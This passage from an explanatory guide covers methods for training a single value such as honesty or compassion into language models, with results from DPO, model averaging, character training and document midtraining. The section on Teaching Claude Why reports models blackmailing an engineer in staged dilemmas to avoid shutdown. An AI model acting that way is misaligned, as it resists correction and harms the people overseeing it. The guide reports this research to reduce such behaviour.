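One-sided labels are a problem here too. If the honest answer wins every time, its reward gap is infinite, and no finite kindness score can balance it. The formula suggests that swapping the roles could avoid this. The developer would train a regularised reward model for honesty, to keep its scores finite, and take the pairs from general preference data, where labels conflict more often. Zhou and colleagues didn't test that arrangement on single-value data.

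A developer may want to set a minimum for one value rather than balance it against another, for example by making a model as honest as possible without letting its kindness fall below its current level. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) treats this as a constrained optimisation problem. In its toy example, where prompts and answers are numbers between 0 and 1, several existing methods missed the best available trade-offs, while the constrained method came close to them. This gives some reason to doubt that any of these methods finds the best balance, but a toy example can't show how they compare on a language model.

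### Averaging trained models

To average models, the developer trains one copy for honesty and another for kindness from the same starting point, then takes a weighted average of their parameters:

$$\theta=w\,\theta_{\text{honesty}}+(1-w)\,\theta_{\text{kindness}}$$

After those two DPO runs, each new balance takes almost no extra computation, whereas mixing and MODPO both need another run for each value of $w$. But a model's behaviour isn't a linear function of its parameters, so a model halfway between two others may not behave like a compromise between them. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, the averaged models were worse than MODPO's at both values of β.

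Averaging can cancel side effects that differ between the two models. But if both training runs made the model refuse less often, the averaged model will probably refuse less often too.

A developer can also average the honesty model with its starting model, which shrinks the whole update. The effect is hard to predict, as Yang Liu et al. found when they halved the last update of their models.

### Training several values at once

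Andy Liu et al. more recently tested mixtures of datasets that were each for a single value. They trained 64 copies of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO, each on six values with 2,000 pairs per value. They wanted to know whether a model holds to a set of values more firmly when the values are similar to each other.

They measured the similarity of a set by its coherence, the average cosine between the persona vectors of its values:

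$$C=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{i<j}\cos(v_i,v_j)$$

Six values form 15 pairs. To cover a wide range of coherence, the researchers drew 100,000 random sets, divided that range into four equal bands and took 16 sets from each.

They tested each model on 300 scenarios in which one of its six values conflicted with a value outside the set. They first had the model answer normally. Then they gave it the same request, followed by an answer that violated its value, presented as its own, and the user message "Tell me more". In the gardening scenario, the planted answer was to prune the roses and not bother asking a local expert. A robust model would retract that advice. The robustness score is the share of the model's originally good answers that stayed good after this treatment.

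Sets with higher coherence gave more robust models, with a rank correlation of 0.43. This result held for two other measures of robustness, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.62. Coherence calculated from the values' written descriptions had a correlation with robustness of only 0.12, which could have been chance.

A correlation of 0.43 means that picking the more coherent of two sets would give the more robust model about 65% of the time. The rate would probably be lower for two ordinary sets, because the researchers deliberately included many extreme ones.

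The correlation also can't show that coherence caused the robustness. Coherent sets contain different values from incoherent ones, and some values may be easier to defend. Six similar values may also act like one value with 12,000 pairs, giving the model more training on the same theme. To separate these explanations, researchers could put each value into both a coherent and an incoherent set, compare how well it holds up in each, and repeat the test with different amounts of data.

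Robustness is also not the same as doing less damage. In every scenario, a model counts as robust if it keeps putting its trained value ahead of another good value. A developer who adds "resisting crowd agreement" and "honest uncomfortable truths" to an honesty dataset may get a model that is harder to talk out of being candid, but those values don't protect its warmth. Protecting warmth requires including pairs about warmth, which would probably make the set less coherent. The study didn't measure what would be lost by doing this, because its robustness test included no single-value models and it didn't report the side effects of the 64 sets.

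### DPO followed by the model's own reflections

Open Character Training, the method that Maiya and colleagues used for their 11 personas, adds a second stage after DPO. The developer first writes roughly ten first-person statements, such as "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously". A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts with these statements as instructions, and its answers become the chosen ones. The rejected answers come from the model being trained, which responds without them. DPO then runs at β = 0.1, with a small SFT term on the chosen answers and an extra KL penalty for stability.

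In the second stage, the new model writes its own training data. It answers ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a long biography covering its beliefs and values, 1,000 times each. It also holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Training ends with one epoch of SFT on these 12,000 transcripts. The aim is for the model to fill in details of the character that the ten statements left out.

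To test how well the personas lasted, the researchers had the original model answer a question and then asked the trained model to "tell me more". They used a classifier to try to identify the persona from the second answer. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
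| DPO and reflections | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

A judge model also rated the answers more coherent after the second stage in 75% to 88% of comparisons. Overall, the method takes a moderate amount of compute and labour for models of this size, since both stages use LoRA and nobody has to label any pairs.

It isn't clear that reflection caused the improvement. The second stage trains the model on 12,000 more examples of the persona, and the study didn't test the same amount of extra training on ordinary answers in character. The pairs also have the weakness that Curci and colleagues found, because one model wrote all the chosen answers and another wrote all the rejected ones. The classifier recognises a manner of speaking, so a high score doesn't show that a candid persona would mention the missing rent.

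The evidence on damage is mixed. Maiya and colleagues report that the only notable losses on five standard benchmarks came from the malevolent persona, whose instructions included giving misleading advice. But their results also show losses for the persona closest to honesty, which they describe as candid, telling hard truths and putting human flourishing first. Training on this persona lowered Qwen's TruthfulQA score from 54.7% to 47.9% and Llama's from 45.9% to 42.9%, but hardly changed Gemma's. A model trained to sound candid can therefore get more facts wrong.

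The study also has a useful way of finding side effects. The researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which it had picked, and a judge inferred the choice from the answer. They used 25,000 such choices among about 150 traits to rank the traits before and after training. Training in a persona suppressed opposing traits that weren't mentioned in the ten statements. With the caring persona, the three models' rankings became much more alike, and their average correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.87. This is a broad change in character, so it suits a developer who wants a whole persona better than one who wants only more honesty.

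### Teaching compassion with documents

A developer can also try to instil a value before preference training, by midtraining the model on documents that connect AI systems with that value. The documents look like ordinary text, and the model is trained to predict them as in pretraining.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, compared training on synthetic documents with training on questions and answers. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 2,500 synthetic reports and policy papers that linked concern for animals to good results, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. The table shows both copies' scores on an early version of ANIMA, the animal welfare benchmark, before and after further SFT on unrelated instructions.

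| Unrelated examples | Documents | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

In the first row, the document model had 27 times as many tokens to learn from, so the comparison can't show that the format is why documents look almost twice as effective. The documents were long and every token counted towards the loss, which gave 5.12 million tokens about compassion. In the other dataset, only the answers counted, and they averaged 74 tokens each, for a total of 0.19 million.

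After 5,000 unrelated examples, the document model had lost its advantage. About a third of the change came from the other model improving, which is odd because the extra data had nothing to do with animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the cause was a difference in structure between the two sets of questions and answers. The document model also lost much of its compassion, mostly within the first 2,500 examples. The type of later data matters too. *Helpfulness Hurts* found that general helpfulness examples eroded compassion but programming examples did not.

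The researchers found no significant side effects on power-seeking, resistance to jailbreaks or commonsense reasoning, though they ran each test only once. Models trained on the animal documents also showed more compassion towards humans, whom the documents never mentioned, than models trained on documents about urban density. The difference remained after later SFT.

The score also depended on which model wrote the documents. With the same template, it was 46.7% for documents from one of Google's Gemini models, 37.3% for those from a Grok model and 38.4% for those from a Claude model.

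The method is less suited to honesty because its templates contained made-up research findings, which someone training a model to be honest may not want to use. The templates had institutions "confirm" that kindness to animals improves results, and one credited Berkeley researchers with discovering that helpful AI systems naturally develop empathy.

### What happened with Gemini 3 Flash

Google DeepMind's team first trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing Gemini as having the desired traits, then on synthetic conversations in which Gemini displayed them, mostly by advising users on difficult situations. Training on the conversations worked well even on tests that looked quite different from them, such as tasks with tools, or users who became more and more delusional over several turns.

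The documents were much harder to use. The team spent weeks without a positive result and often damaged the model's general abilities. Early versions of the model could list the traits when asked about important values, but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Training seemed to work better when it started from the pretrained model, before SFT had taught it to chat.

The team also tried preference training. Ordinary DPO made the rejected answers extremely unlikely without making the preferred answers more likely. A bounded version of DPO avoided this, but it was only sometimes slightly better than SFT and its settings were harder to tune. The team concluded it wasn't worth using. This was an informal report on one model, but it is direct evidence against assuming that a value needs DPO.

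Its most useful lesson for anyone building pairs is that a model can overlearn a pattern repeated across the dataset, even when each example is reasonable. The team wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was vague, and wrote examples in which it did so. The model learned to ask all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". The team then built a tool that searches a whole dataset for patterns that appear too often.

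In one test, removing all examples that opened by validating the user's emotions reduced the share of the model's answers that opened this way from 26% to 20%, but the model confirmed users' delusions about as often as before. This supports the distinction between validating a feeling and agreeing with a false belief. It also shows that a model can learn a pattern from its data without any effect on the test score where a developer would expect to see it.

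### Teaching the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from misbehaving in staged dilemmas, where a model might, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of the experiments used SFT on Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across three kinds of dilemma.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
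|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Claude behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with Claude discussing its ethical reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little, given how closely they resembled the test. Adding reasons helped much more. The advice examples used a twenty-eighth as much data as the largest set and did just as well, even though the user, not Claude, had to make the decision in them. They also gave the best overall results on a separate, broader audit.

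We can't attribute the improvement to the reasons alone. To make the advice examples, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution in view. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%. Rewriting may have improved the reasoning, but it may also have corrected poor judgements in the drafts.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Unlike the Llama model's compassion, this improvement lasted through later training. One likely reason is that the later stage was reinforcement learning on harmlessness, which pushed the model in the same direction. The Llama model's later training data did not reinforce compassion.

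In the candle shop example, a developer could have the chosen review explain why it is better to hear about the missing rent now than to discover it after signing a lease. Explanations make answers longer, so the rejected review would need to be about as long. None of these studies tested whether reasons help as much in preference pairs as in SFT.

If training runs are cheap enough, a developer can also try many recipes and keep the one with the fewest side effects. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do this for 10 faults, including deception and sycophancy. The agents searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained a model for about half an hour at a time on a single GPU. For privacy violations, they tested their methods on three benchmarks, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers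 can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). The best methods significantly reduced all 10 faults while largely preserving general ability, and outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who each had up to eight hours. But preserving general ability is easier than preserving other values, as the warm models with stable MMLU scores showed.

Anthropic's researchers are cautious about how far such successes extend. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post sets out a research team's priorities and isn't an experiment, but Lindsey has seen a good deal of such training. The post is also consistent with the work of Kutasov and colleagues, whose most obvious approach generalised poorly and whose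 best dataset came out of many attempts. A developer's first attempt at training a value will therefore probably work mainly on prompts like those in the training data.

### An order of checks for training one value

The order below puts the cheap checks first, since several of them can save a wasted training run.

1. Test the starting model. Measure its honesty with and without a system prompt asking for honesty, because the prompt may be enough. Run all the later tests now as well, to have something to compare with. Then read the model's own answers next to a sample of the chosen ones. If its own answers are already more honest, the pairs could make it worse.

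2. Check the value gap. A judge model's confidence isn't enough, so someone should read about 100 pairs. The developer should also calculate how well length, formatting and tone predict the label, and look for any phrase or opening that appears in a large share of the chosen answers.

3. Choose β by experiment. A reasonable plan is to start at 0.1, try one higher and one lower value with the same learning rate, and save several copies of the model during each run. Among the copies that are honest enough, the best candidate is the one that has changed least in other ways. The developer should also watch for displacement during each run.

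4. Test values that were not trained. The list should be fixed before training and include some values that seem unrelated to honesty. Each value needs some prompts where it conflicts with honesty and others where it doesn't. If there is time for more runs, one with a different random seed and one with random labels are the most useful comparisons.

5. Measure refusals in both directions. Harmful requests need to be matched with harmless ones that sound similar, such as a question about the temperature at which candle wax catches fire. Small tests are unreliable here. If refusals of harmless requests rise from 2% to 5%, a test with 100 prompts will often miss it, because the difference is barely larger than its standard error. With 500 prompts, it is about two and a half times the standard error.

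6. Repeat the tests after later training. If another stage will follow, the developer should run it on a copy of the model first. If not, a few thousand ordinary instruction examples will do, since 2,500 were enough to remove much of the Llama model's compassion. The honesty test should include conversations in which the model seems to have flattered the user already and the user asks for more. If honesty fades, the developer can mix honesty examples into the later data or move the DPO stage closer to the end, then test again.
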